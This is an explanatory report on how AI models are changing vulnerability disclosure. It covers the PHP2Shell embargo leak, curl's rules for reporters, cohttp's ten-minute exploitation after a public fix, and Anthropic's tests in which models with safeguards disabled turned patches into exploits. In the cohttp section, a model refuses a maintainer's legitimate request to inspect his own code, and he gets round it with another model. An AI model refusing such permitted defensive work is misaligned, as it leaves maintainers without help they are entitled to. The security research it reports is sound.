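One way to respond to the volume of reports is to send a fix with the report. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes a programme, run with OpenAI, in which the firm's engineers search open-source projects with OpenAI's models, check what the models find, and work on fixes with the maintainers. In its first week, the programme produced 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and 51 issues across 19 projects, including curl, Go and Python. Maintainers had already merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. These figures leave out most of what went through private channels. More than 30 projects had joined by then, and Trail of Bits planned to publish further results as more findings cleared disclosure.

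Maintainers merged an impressive 58% of the pull requests within about a week, but not all of these repaired vulnerabilities. Some of the changes added automatic security checks to python.org, made a confirmation message clearer for administrators of the Python package index, or proposed new features for a cryptography library. Trail of Bits suggests that its best contributions were not bug fixes or security fixes.

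Stenberg says that for each report he verifies the claim, judges its importance, writes a patch, works out when the bug first appeared, writes an advisory, and discusses all of it with the reporter and the rest of the team. A supplied patch replaces one of those tasks but has to be reviewed. A few of the patches suggested in the OSS Scanner reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

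The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, received a group of private reports from Patch the Planet and wrote all eight fixes themselves within hours. People who know the code well may need only a clear description of the problem, and reading a stranger's patch could have slowed the aiohttp maintainers down.

The best argument for patches is that automated checks can reject bad ones. curl runs about 200 automatic jobs on every pull request, and Stenberg sees no need for a person to spend time on one until they pass. Written reports have no comparable filter. Some wrong patches passed every test in AIxCC, so the filter is imperfect, but it removes many bad patches before a maintainer has to look at them. For flaws of low or medium severity, the curl project now says a pull request is even better than an issue.

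Whether a patch helps seems to depend mostly on the people supporting it. The security company Aisle has found 35 published curl vulnerabilities with AI tools over about a year, and its employees have written dozens of changes to curl's code. Stenberg says curl has never worked this way with any other security organisation, and he credits the skilled people behind the tools as well as the findings. A small patch with a test probably saves work if its submitter will answer questions and revise it, but a patch that an agent generated and nobody will defend is one more thing to review. Providing this support takes a lot of engineers' time. Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers to cover 19 projects, while Anthropic has reported findings to 680 projects.

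### A novice's report through an intermediary

Few people who report vulnerabilities can offer that kind of help. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, published in November 2026, Otto (2026), a journalist at the news site CyberScoop, described finding a flaw with two free AI models and no coding experience. On a model's advice, he looked at WordPress plugins that manage files and chose one with more than 40,000 active installations. He found, tested and reported the flaw in six hours. It could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes to a site.

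Otto sent the report to Patchstack, a company that collects reports of flaws in WordPress software. The report was validated within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE. Reporting through such a company is sensible for a beginner, because someone who checks plugin flaws every day decides whether the claim is real before the plugin's developers have to. The process on anchor.host, however, reserves such platforms for real, high-impact findings and sends the rest, which are the majority, directly to the vendor.

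An intermediary is also one more party holding the exploit details. Otto's conversations with the two models presumably contain them too, and a novice is unlikely to know that those copies need deleting.

### What a usable report needs

Projects can get better reports by writing down what counts as a vulnerability. Trail of Bits found that models rate nearly everything critical without such guidance, and that the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, cut false positives dramatically. It recommends adding an AGENTS.md file that lists the documents AI agents should consult.

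For reporters, curl's rules and Stenberg's posts amount to a fairly short specification:

- A person writes the first paragraph and explains the problem briefly. For Quillpix, it might read: "The latest release crashes when it opens the attached image. We believe the same fault lets whoever made the image run commands. No special settings are needed." The full machine-written report can follow.
- The report goes through the channel the project has chosen, which for curl is never email. OSS Scanner emailed its 45 findings in one archive, and Stenberg spent several days turning them into separate issues, although Anthropic's policy is to agree a pace before sending a large batch.
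- A reproducer triggers the flaw on the latest release and on the current development code. curl closes reports of low or medium severity that affect only releases more than three years old.
- The claimed severity follows the project's own definitions and takes account of its list of things that are not vulnerabilities. curl does not use CVSS, so a score of 9.8 tells its maintainers nothing.
- The reporter stays to help with the fix. Among Stenberg's reasons for ending the bounty were reporters who would argue at length that their finding was critical but rarely helped to repair it.

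## The PHP flaws of October 2026: sharing exploits under embargo

PHP is a programming language that runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates. The maintainer of a small library can often release a fix with little outside help, but PHP's maintainers depend on other organisations to get a fix onto servers. Those organisations can prepare only if they learn about the flaw before the public does. In October 2026, close to 100 vendors were preparing for fixes to two critical PHP flaws when the news leaked. Under the right conditions, either flaw could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. People soon called the pair PHP2Shell, after an exploit tool that appeared in a leaked screenshot.

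### From the first report to the fix

Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP on 30 July through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported a critical flaw that the firm had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the cloud security firm Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published on the day of the security release, credits Wiz with finding both flaws independently.

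Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, reports that Calif already had a minimal exploit running in a container when it asked for an urgent meeting with Dusch, the PHP Foundation's AI security engineer. Once PHP's security team saw it, everyone agreed that the flaw was real.

A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of this fault in 2024. It was in code that nearly every request uses, and each fix the security team considered risked breaking existing websites, making servers easier to knock offline, or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and few of its members knew that code well, so work on a fix stopped and restarted for months.

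The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure, and the team is changing its process so that a majority can decide. In 2024 someone had suggested a theoretical attack, but nobody had found a way to carry it out, and clearer problems came first. Calif's report made the fix the top priority, from 11 August, for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. Since the team had already known about the fault for two years, this is good evidence for sending a PoC with a report.

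| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first report |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the fault | 0 |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack it | 13 |
| 27 August | PHP opens an advisory | 16 |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more ways to attack it | 38 |
| 25 September | A developer proposes a fix | 45 |
| 18 October | The developers finish the fix | 68 |
| 20 October | The news leaks | 70 |
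| 21 October | PHP releases the fix, a day earlier than planned | 71 |

Daubois notes that the fix changed 390 files. Dusch told Barnes that the developers had to repair every place where the same mistake occurred, because missing one would mean another release. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, and that one of those fixes completed a repair the developers had left unfinished in October. The leak probably didn't cause the omission, since it happened two days after the developers had finished the October fix.

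Under Anthropic's coming 30-day rule, details of the first flaw would have been due on 10 September, fifteen days before anyone proposed a fix. Even a 14-day extension would have ended a day before the proposal. Anthropic says it will negotiate longer windows for infrastructure that is hard to update, and PHP would surely qualify. Google's Project Zero allows almost no exceptions to its rule. Its current 90-day window would have lasted until 9 November, but the 60-day window that starts in February would have closed on 10 October, before the fix was finished.

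### Who learned early, and what they received

PHP's developers publish source code, but most administrators install packages that someone else has built from it. The fix therefore had to go through the Linux distributors Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, the official container images, and the many images that other people build on them. PHP's team also helped coordinate fixes for old versions that it no longer supports.

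| Recipient | What they received before the release | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PHP's security team | Calif's minimal exploit | Confirm the flaw and write a fix |
| Linux distributors | The patch | Have packages ready on release day |
| Firewall vendors such as Cloudflare | Early notice and help from PHP's team | Write rules to protect sites that update late |
| Large cloud hosts | Early contact from OpenAI and Wiz | Prepare their services |
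| US agencies and international partners | Early contact from OpenAI and its partners | Prepare a government response |
| Chainguard, which supplies container images | A hint on 16 October and full details on 17 October | Help to test the fix and build images |
| The public | The release time and severity score, on 20 October | Plan an urgent update |

OpenAI and Wiz approached the cloud hosts because PHP's team had no direct contacts at some of them. This was useful, since a volunteer project is unlikely to know whom to call at every large hosting company. But it also meant that PHP's team did not personally know everyone who was keeping the flaws secret.

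The recipients' needs are less distinct than they look in the table. A distributor that adapts the fix to an old version needs a way to test the result. A firewall vendor needs to know what a malicious request looks like, which reveals much of the attack method. Both need more than a warning, but not necessarily an exploit that takes control of a server.

PHP handled the flaws through advisories on GitHub. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) had warned in August that a GitHub advisory has no field for an embargo or disclosure date, so maintainers must agree the timeline with the reporter themselves. An email is enough when there is one reporter, but in this case close to 100 vendors had to follow the same date, and when it changed, someone had to tell all of them within hours.

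### OpenAI's five-stage proposal

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a general process for critical flaws in widely used software, based on its two months of work on PHP. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. They also use the most capable AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
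2. Affected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older release, a host might test a temporary protection, and a security vendor might write firewall rules.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP, they contacted CISA, the national cyber director's office, the White House's AI task force (the Super Intelligence Force) and partners abroad.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
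5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and keep helping while operators install the fix.

OpenAI would use three criteria to decide which organisations to tell early: their role in protecting others, how long they need to act, and whether they can handle sensitive information. It would apply the same criteria to comparable organisations, and the maintainers would make the final decision.

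Those who qualify would receive only what their job requires. This might range from network logs with signs of an attack, so that an operator can check whether anyone has broken in, to a working PoC. For Quillpix, a photo service might get the log patterns, and an operating-system project might get the patch and the crashing image. Only the maintainer might get the script that runs commands, and only if the severity were in doubt. This applies the need-to-know rule of ISO/IEC 30111 to many organisations at once, and a leak from a less trusted recipient would also reveal less.

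The rule is sensible but gives less protection than the range from logs to exploits suggests. Distributors need the patch to do their job, and Dusch says anyone can now turn a patch, or even a compiled program, into an exploit much faster than before. Withholding the PoC from a distributor that has the patch therefore removes some of the risk, but probably not most of it. OpenAI itself warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

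Under the proposal, the timetable could also change if attackers start using the flaw, the details leak, a public patch reveals them, or slow repair work increases the risk to users. This is an improvement on OpenAI's usual policy, which has no fixed deadline. But OpenAI leaves open two questions that the leak the day before had made urgent: how long a disclosure window should last, and how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak.

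OpenAI also asks whether a government or an operator should use a vulnerability to repair a system that it owns or manages but can no longer log in to. OpenAI imagines permanent scanning of the whole internet that would either alert site owners or patch their systems. Someone would have to keep a reliable exploit ready for as long as unpatched systems remained, which could be years. Ruth's company plans to destroy its exploit 30 days after the fixed service passes its retest, but it would be impossible to set such a date for an exploit that is also used for repairs. The five-stage plan, as Zorz describes it, doesn't include a date for recipients to delete their PoCs either.

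### How the secret got out

The Foundation says coordination worked well until two days before the planned release on Thursday 22 October. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the two CVE identifiers began to circulate on forums and social media at around 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, without technical details but with a wrong release time and the mistaken score of 10.0.

The anonymous Hacker News post with the 10.0 score was part of this first wave, and people copied screenshots of it to other sites before it came down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user who broke the news said they did not know of any restrictions. If so, the user broke no promise, because an embargo binds only people who agree to it. Someone who knew about the embargo had probably told them the news, directly or through others.

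PHP's team moved the release to Wednesday and announced it publicly. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes the notice, in which the team set the release for 14:00 UTC and reserved the right to release earlier if details became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared. The team did not release at once because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to install it.

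A screenshot of the PHP2Shell tool, credited to Calif, leaked the same day. At around 20:00 UTC, Calif published a video of its PoC and then deleted it, but copies had already spread. The security firm watchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real, posted both CVE numbers, and complained that everyone was supposed to wait until Thursday. Daubois blames several people for choosing not to wait. That seems fair for watchTowr, but Constantin says Calif published its video by accident, and the forum user says their own disclosure was also accidental.

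The video and the screenshot showed that a working exploit existed, and watchTowr's post confirmed the rumour. None of this was exploit code, but Chainguard's experience suggests that it still gave attackers useful information.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says one of the original researchers told his company on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the same problem on its own, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt asking for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. It confirmed the match when it received the full details on Saturday. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) retells this account.

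If Lorenc is right, the product's name was enough for a skilled team to find the flaw overnight. Tuesday's first leak made at least the name public nearly 23 hours before the release. Most attackers don't have Chainguard's tools or staff, and the hint may have contained more than Lorenc mentions. Still, the old assumption that a leak without technical details is harmless looks unsafe, as does Project Zero's practice of naming a product soon after reporting a flaw in it.

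The case also supports Anthropic's claim that different finders are increasingly discovering the same bug. At least four organisations found this fault between 11 August and 16 October. But they weren't a random sample, because Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme and Chainguard had a reason to look at PHP that week. The case therefore shows how quickly people can find a flaw again once they know where to look, not how likely someone is to find it without that knowledge.

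The leak created work for many people. *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Ondřej Surý, a volunteer, prepared installable packages after PHP moved the release forward. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that many sites went offline as a precaution. Screenshots of supposed exploits also circulated. Dusch checked several and found that the exploits worked only against a specially modified container, not the standard one, much like the fake React2Shell exploits.

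### Chainguard's decision to release early

At 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, Chainguard published container images that included the fix, about six hours before PHP's own release. PHP had scheduled that release for 14:00, and a joint statement from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the actual time as 13:40.

Chainguard's images gave anyone who downloaded them a fixed copy of PHP to study while other distributors were still preparing theirs. The PHP Foundation complained that this "disregarded weeks of work by many parties toward a coordinated disclosure". Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member who says he wrote its statement, puts the number of vendors keeping to the embargo at close to 100. He says the group had reviewed the embargo repeatedly as new information came in, and that Chainguard acted alone without contacting PHP's team. Dusch objects that a company can hardly claim to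 be working on security if it leaves most people exposed.

Lorenc praised the maintainers and apologised for adding to their stress, but defended his decision. His company had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, so he reasoned that attackers could do the same. Much about the coming fixes was already public. By Tuesday night, he says, several other security vendors in the group had confirmed seeing exploits in the wild, and coordinated disclosure guidelines allow an early release in that situation. He made the decision after a video call with several other researchers. He says he told the group immediately, and that Chainguard made the images available to everyone, not only its customers.

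Adermann and Lorenc give conflicting accounts of who was told. Both could be describing the same events if Lorenc wrote to a channel of researchers and vendors but did not contact the people at PHP who controlled the date. Barnes notes that neither man says exactly whom Chainguard told, or when. A written plan naming one person to call before any early release would have prevented this part of the argument.

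Barnes sides firmly with the Foundation. He argues that the six hours gained were not worth the disruption to everyone else, and that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo could last, because someone is always probing. The second argument is slightly overstated. Attackers scan PHP sites constantly, but a request designed for an unpublished flaw is unusual and suggests that someone has learned about the flaw.

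Lorenc's first two reasons are strong reasons to release the fix sooner, but much weaker reasons for one company to release it alone. If attackers could find the flaw overnight, every PHP site was in danger, and Chainguard's images could protect only the sites that used them. Everyone else needed packages that did not exist yet. Under PHP's notice, evidence of exploitation was grounds for an earlier release, but the decision belonged to PHP's team.

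On the public evidence, Chainguard should have pressed PHP's team to bring the whole release forward and kept to the group's decision. This would be less clear if attackers had already been breaking into servers, because Chainguard's customers would have had good reason to want the fix at once and waiting for slower distributors would have done real harm.

### Whether attackers were already using the flaws

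The earliest reported attack is an exploitation attempt that Amazon recorded four days before the patches, which would be 17 October (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several other security companies also saw attempts before the release. Daubois cites another report of early attacks on the morning of 21 October.

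Adermann denies that anyone had confirmed an exploit. In his account, vendors had reported only people "probing, trying to exploit", and nobody had reported a successful attack by the time of the release. The Foundation says its security team had not identified a functional exploit in use by then. (Calif, OpenAI and Chainguard had working exploits, so the Foundation must mean exploits in attackers' hands.)

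Amazon recorded an attempt, and Adermann agrees that people were making attempts. The accounts differ over whether attempts count as exploitation, and the usual definitions don't settle that. Under CVSS version 4.0, a flaw counts as Attacked even if the reported attacks failed. Lorenc would have had a fair case that exploitation had begun if the vendors in the group had agreed to use that definition, but not under Adermann's stricter one.

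Amazon's record is the most interesting evidence because it concerns 17 October, before the rumours started. By Tuesday night, anyone who had read the rumours could have been firing guesses at PHP servers, but a request on 17 October that really matched one of the flaws would have come from someone who had inside knowledge or had discovered the flaw themselves. That person was not necessarily an attacker. A researcher covered by the embargo might have tried an exploit on a server that turned out to belong to Amazon, or a company might have been checking its own systems. A security company may also recognise an attempt only later, when it searches old logs for a newly learned pattern. Lorenc could not have relied on Amazon's record on Tuesday night unless Amazon had already found it.

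The Foundation's evidence has limits too. Its small team was finishing a release and could not inspect the world's web servers, and a careful attacker would have tried to leave few traces. The team's failure to find a working exploit is some evidence that attackers weren't using one widely, but weak evidence that nobody had one.

Events after the release are also hard to interpret. On 30 October, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) said that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted". Five days later, the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described a new "chained exploit" that "ravages servers". Both could be right if attackers needed a couple of weeks to build a chain that worked against unpatched sites. Even if the November headline is accurate, it describes attacks after the fix was public, so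 it can't show that Lorenc was right about 20 October.

Ferreira's article also pointed out that the maintainers knew about the bug in 2024, which the Foundation had admitted on the day of the release. Its developers knew then that a fault existed, but not how to exploit it. This is a reason to criticise the slow repair, but it is not evidence that they withheld a working exploit for two years.

In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of early break-ins doesn't settle this by itself, because administrators installed an urgent fix, firewall vendors blocked attacks and some sites went offline. These measures would have reduced the damage from a real emergency.

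### Reporting duties in the EU and China

The embargo was voluntary, but some of the companies involved also had legal duties. On 11 September 2026, less than six weeks before the leak, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) began to require manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products to a national incident response team and ENISA. Under Article 14, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such a vulnerability, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available.

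The duty depends on the question that divided Adermann and Lorenc. The regulation defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. A failed attempt does not seem to meet that definition, nor does a researcher's test on their own server. If Adermann is right, the flaws had probably not triggered the duty before the release. If Lorenc had reliable evidence of successful attacks on Tuesday night, Chainguard would have had until Wednesday night to send an early warning, assuming its images count as a product on the EU market. The same would apply to any other manufacturer with that evidence whose product contained PHP.

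PHP's volunteers do not count as manufacturers, because they give the software away without a commercial purpose. The regulation places lighter duties on "stewards", organisations that support open-source software over the long term, and the PHP Foundation may well be one. Article 24 will require stewards involved in development to report exploited flaws, but only from 11 December 2027. From the same date, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to report it to whoever maintains the component.

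A manufacturer can comply without handing over a PoC, because the notification need only describe the general nature of the flaw and the exploit. But the team that receives the notification normally passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available, which could add more than twenty recipients to an embargo. The regulation allows this sharing to be delayed on security grounds, including when a flaw is under coordinated disclosure, and a manufacturer in PHP's situation would be wise to ask for a delay.

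China's rules focus more on who may publish or share. The *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021, apply to vendors, network operators and researchers in China. Article 9 forbids researchers to publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, unless they first assess the need with the vendor and report to the authorities. It also forbids them to publish or provide tools made to exploit vulnerabilities to endanger networks. A company in China that posted a video like Calif's before the fix would have risked breaking the rule on early publication. It is less clear whether a PoC sent privately to a defender counts as a forbidden tool.

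Article 9 also conflicts more directly with OpenAI's proposal, because it bars people from giving undisclosed vulnerability information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. A researcher in China could report a flaw to PHP, but could not lawfully send the details to an American firewall vendor to help it prepare rules. The vendor would have to get them from PHP's team.

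Article 7 requires vendors in China to report a flaw in their product to the industry ministry's platform within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The report must include the flaw's technical characteristics and likely impact. If any vendor preparing for the PHP release was subject to that rule, telling it about the flaws would in effect have told the Chinese government too. A maintainer may accept this, since Chinese websites also need protection, but should decide before sending the patch.

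### How many organisations to tell

At CERT/CC's illustrative leak rate, 100 recipients have about a 10% chance of a leak. That may be too low for PHP, because several people at each vendor may know about the flaws. If ten people at each vendor knew, the chance would be 63%. We can't tell from one leak which figure is closer, but a plan for this many vendors should assume that a leak is quite possible.

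A rough calculation helps to decide whether adding one more organisation is worth the risk. Let *s* be the share of all PHP sites that the organisation protects, and *d* the number of days sooner it can protect them if it hears early. Let *p* be the chance that it leaks, and *L* the number of extra days for which a leak would expose every site. Telling it reduces the total exposure if:

*s* × *d* > *p* × *L*

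Suppose early notice protects the recipient's sites one day sooner, a leak exposes all sites for one extra day, and the chance of a leak is one in a thousand. A distributor whose packages serve 10% of sites passes, because the benefit is a hundred times the risk. A host with 0.02% of sites fails, because the risk is five times the benefit. The break-even share is 0.1%. A firewall vendor that gets early notice and covers thousands of sites may still protect the host's customers.

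OpenAI's three criteria closely match the terms of this inequality. An organisation's protective role is *s*, the time it needs determines *d*, and its ability to handle sensitive information determines *p*. Giving each recipient only what its job requires should reduce *L*, since a leaked log pattern is less useful to an attacker than a leaked exploit. The calculation is crude and treats all sites as equally important, though a hospital's may matter far more than a hobbyist's. But it explains why a few distributors and firewall vendors belong in the early group while most individual hosts do not.

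AI increases both the benefit and the risk of giving distributors advance notice. If attackers can quickly turn a published patch into an exploit, each day sooner that a distributor ships the fix protects its users from more attacks. If attackers can find a flaw from little more than the product's name, even a vague leak is dangerous. Neither effect obviously outweighs the other. Together they favour preparing as much as possible in advance and telling most organisations late, so that the time between the widest notice and the release is short. CERT/CC prefers a short embargo to a short list of recipients, which fits this approach well.

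Early notice has limits even when nothing leaks. InfoQ describes operators who used release day to check their systems for PHP, find a source for the fixed version and confirm that the update had reached them. Telling them about the flaw a week earlier would have added thousands of possible leaks. They could have listed their PHP servers at any time without knowing about the flaw.

PHP could coordinate this much because the flaws were exceptional. Lorenc says Chainguard now works through hundreds of disclosures every day, and OpenAI expects findings like the PHP flaws to increase sharply. Vendors can't hold a two-month embargo with 100 participants for every such finding. OpenAI limits its proposal to flaws that affect many products, and maintainers will need to apply that limit strictly.

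For the few flaws that qualify, the group should agree on a plan for leaks before it sends the patch to any outsider. The plan should define exploitation, for example as a successful attack or as two independent reports of requests that match the flaw. It should also name the person who can bring the release forward and a deputy in another time zone, and list the packages that must be ready before anyone publishes. PHP's developers finished their fix on 18 October, so if packages had been ready by the morning of the 20th, the team could have released within an hour of the first leak.

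## When a public fix reveals the exploit: the cohttp case and patch-to-exploit tests

Ruth's company guards the Quillpix script because an attacker without a copy would have to repeat the agent's work. Guarding the script achieves much less if an attacker's own model can repeat that work in an hour. Chainguard's overnight discovery of a PHP flaw began with a hint. A published fix is a much better hint than a product's name, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong.

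### Ten minutes after the cohttp fix

cohttp is a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 its maintainers received a private report of a flaw that let visitors read files outside the folder a server was sharing. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes what happened next. He is a computer science professor at Cambridge, and he wrote the repair with Sapphire Livingstone, whom the release notice, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, credits with the discovery. The finder had used Claude Fable.

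Before studying the flaw in detail, Madhavapeddy asked his own agent to look for problems in how the affected code handled file paths. Claude Fable refused because he has no access to Project Glasswing. He switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which found several related problems. His agent also built a working exploit against a server on his own machine in under a minute. The refusal delayed a maintainer who was trying to fix the flaw, and an attacker could have got around it the same way.

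Madhavapeddy then opened a public pull request so that more people could check the fix. About ten minutes later, his own website began receiving requests that matched the flaw. He concluded that automated tools were monitoring public repositories. Reviewers usually need a few days, and he considers one to two weeks an acceptable time to release. Version 6.3.0 came out on 22 August, about a week after the report.

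His evidence that the fix prompted the requests is their timing and pattern, which make the link plausible but don't prove it. Attackers have sent this general kind of request to web servers for decades, and most public sites receive some. The ten-minute gap is striking only if his site rarely received such requests, and his timeline doesn't include a count from earlier days.

The exploit he built himself is better evidence, although his agent had information about which code to examine and what kind of mistake to look for. Someone who had heard only that cohttp had a security problem would have had to search more widely.

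Madhavapeddy also cites a 2024 experiment in which Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent 15 known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the public CVE description, but only one (7%) when it did not. The experiment did not test patches, and GPT-4 is much too old for the 7% to indicate what an agent can now do unaided.

His more recent figures also need care. He cites a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, down from about 63 days in 2018–19. A negative mean implies that attackers often exploit flaws before a patch exists, and those attackers cannot have learned of the flaws from the patch. The case of marimo, a Python notebook program, is more relevant because no PoC was public when the first exploitation attempt came, nine hours after the advisory.

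Madhavapeddy would keep manual triage but thinks the rest of the process has to change. His main demand, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), is faster patching and release. He points to Google, which sends frequent small updates straight to Chrome users, but concedes that OCaml's maintainers can't do the same because they don't control the machines that run their software. He also quotes a 2026 paper by Pesoli and colleagues, who want models to do the mechanical searching and draft reports so that maintainers can spend their limited time validating, prioritising and releasing fixes.

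### Anthropic's tests of patches

Anthropic has measured much more carefully how much a patch helps an attacker. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models published security patches and asked them to attack the unpatched software. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability that some users have not patched. The researchers turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models for the test.

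One set had 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model received the source code changes, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. Xiao and colleagues removed the maintainers' regression tests and withheld the advisory and the original reporter's PoC. The model had no internet access.

The other set had 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code, so the model had to work from the compiled files, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short advisories. All 21 flaws were more recent than the models' training data.

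Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the tests, had these results:

| | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws for which it produced a crash | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first crash, and to all of them | 12 minutes; about 3 hours | 31 minutes; under 6 hours |
| Flaws for which it produced a full exploit | 8 | 8 |
| Time or cost of the full exploits | First in just under an hour, all in about 12 hours | $15,700, or about $2,000 each |
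| Full exploits by the next-best model | 2 | 0 |

For Firefox, a crash counted only if the PoC crashed the old version and not the patched one. A full exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach, again only on the old version. For Windows, a full exploit had to give an ordinary user account complete control of the machine. These checks rule out most of the fake successes that troubled Cloudflare and the React maintainers.

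The Firefox times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so they apply to an attacker who can run many attempts in parallel. Some flaws were also much more reliable targets than others. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview produced a crash every time for seven of the 18.

The researchers conclude that one person could turn a month's patches into working exploits in a single afternoon. That goes a little beyond their results, because the eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours and the model failed to exploit 10 of the 18 Firefox patches and 13 of the 21 Windows ones.

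The tests were also in some ways easier than a real attack. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine by itself, but in the real browser such an exploit would usually be only the first of several the attacker needs. All the Windows flaws require a foothold on the machine. A real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The researchers told the model which changes were security fixes, whereas someone watching a busy repository has to pick them out from thousands of routine edits.

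In other respects the tests probably understate the danger. Real attackers can make more than three attempts, and they can often read the regression test, which for a flaw like Quillpix's may contain a PoC. Stronger models have also appeared since June. But success rates are lower on another benchmark, ExploitGym, in which agents try to turn 898 known vulnerabilities into exploits. simonw's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of them (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120. Success seems to depend heavily on the choice of flaws and on what the agent is given.

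In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could use most of the flaws to cause a crash, usually quickly, but could fully exploit fewer than half. In deciding what to guard, Ruth should assume that if the Quillpix maintainer publishes a fix, a capable attacker can produce something like the crashing image within the hour, but she should not assume the same of the image that runs commands.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview produced a PoC for 13 of them. A crash alone doesn't prove such a rating wrong, since the rating is about exploitation. But in at least one case the model gained full control through a flaw Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. A company that postpones updates because of these ratings has less time to install them safely than it thinks.

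### Fixes that users cannot install yet

A fix can be public for weeks before users can get it. Developers merge changes into a project's main branch, the shared copy of the code they are working on, and later build a release from it. For the Firefox patches in Anthropic's tests, the median gap between the public fix and the release was 19 days. Mythos Preview built its first exploit from a public fix in less than an hour, and Mozilla released the version of Firefox containing that fix 18 days after publishing it.

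Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes arrive at random times, the average wait for release falls from about 15 days to three or four. An attacker still has several days to read a fix before anyone can install it.

cohttp had this gap twice. The fix was public from the moment Madhavapeddy opened the pull request, but users had no release until 22 August. Many users then get OCaml libraries from a Linux distribution, which has to package the release first. Debian's *CVE-2026-82481*, a page in the distribution's security tracker, still listed every packaged version of cohttp as vulnerable after 6.3.0 came out, including the one in Debian's development branch.

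Even installing 6.3.0 does not protect every application. Some servers use a page's path to decide who may see it. Their developers have to call a new function in cohttp to make that check safe, because the maintainers left the old behaviour as the default to avoid breaking existing programs. The release notice explains this clearly, and attackers can read it too.

A vulnerability's public identifier, its CVE number, may also arrive after the fix. Willison (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports in ten years and then more than 40 in a month. GitHub used to assign a CVE in two or three days but now takes three or four weeks, so rclone publishes fixes marked "CVE-PENDING". Companies that use CVE numbers to decide which updates are urgent may treat such a release as routine, even though attackers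 can find the vulnerability by reading the code changes.

Some projects have tried to close the gap by fixing flaws quietly. Linux developers, especially those who work on networking, often publish a fix without mentioning security and explain its importance only to a closed list. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes how this failed in May. Hyunwoo Kim noticed that the fixes for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient and shared a further patch this way. Someone outside the list saw the change, worked out its purpose and said so publicly, which ended the embargo.

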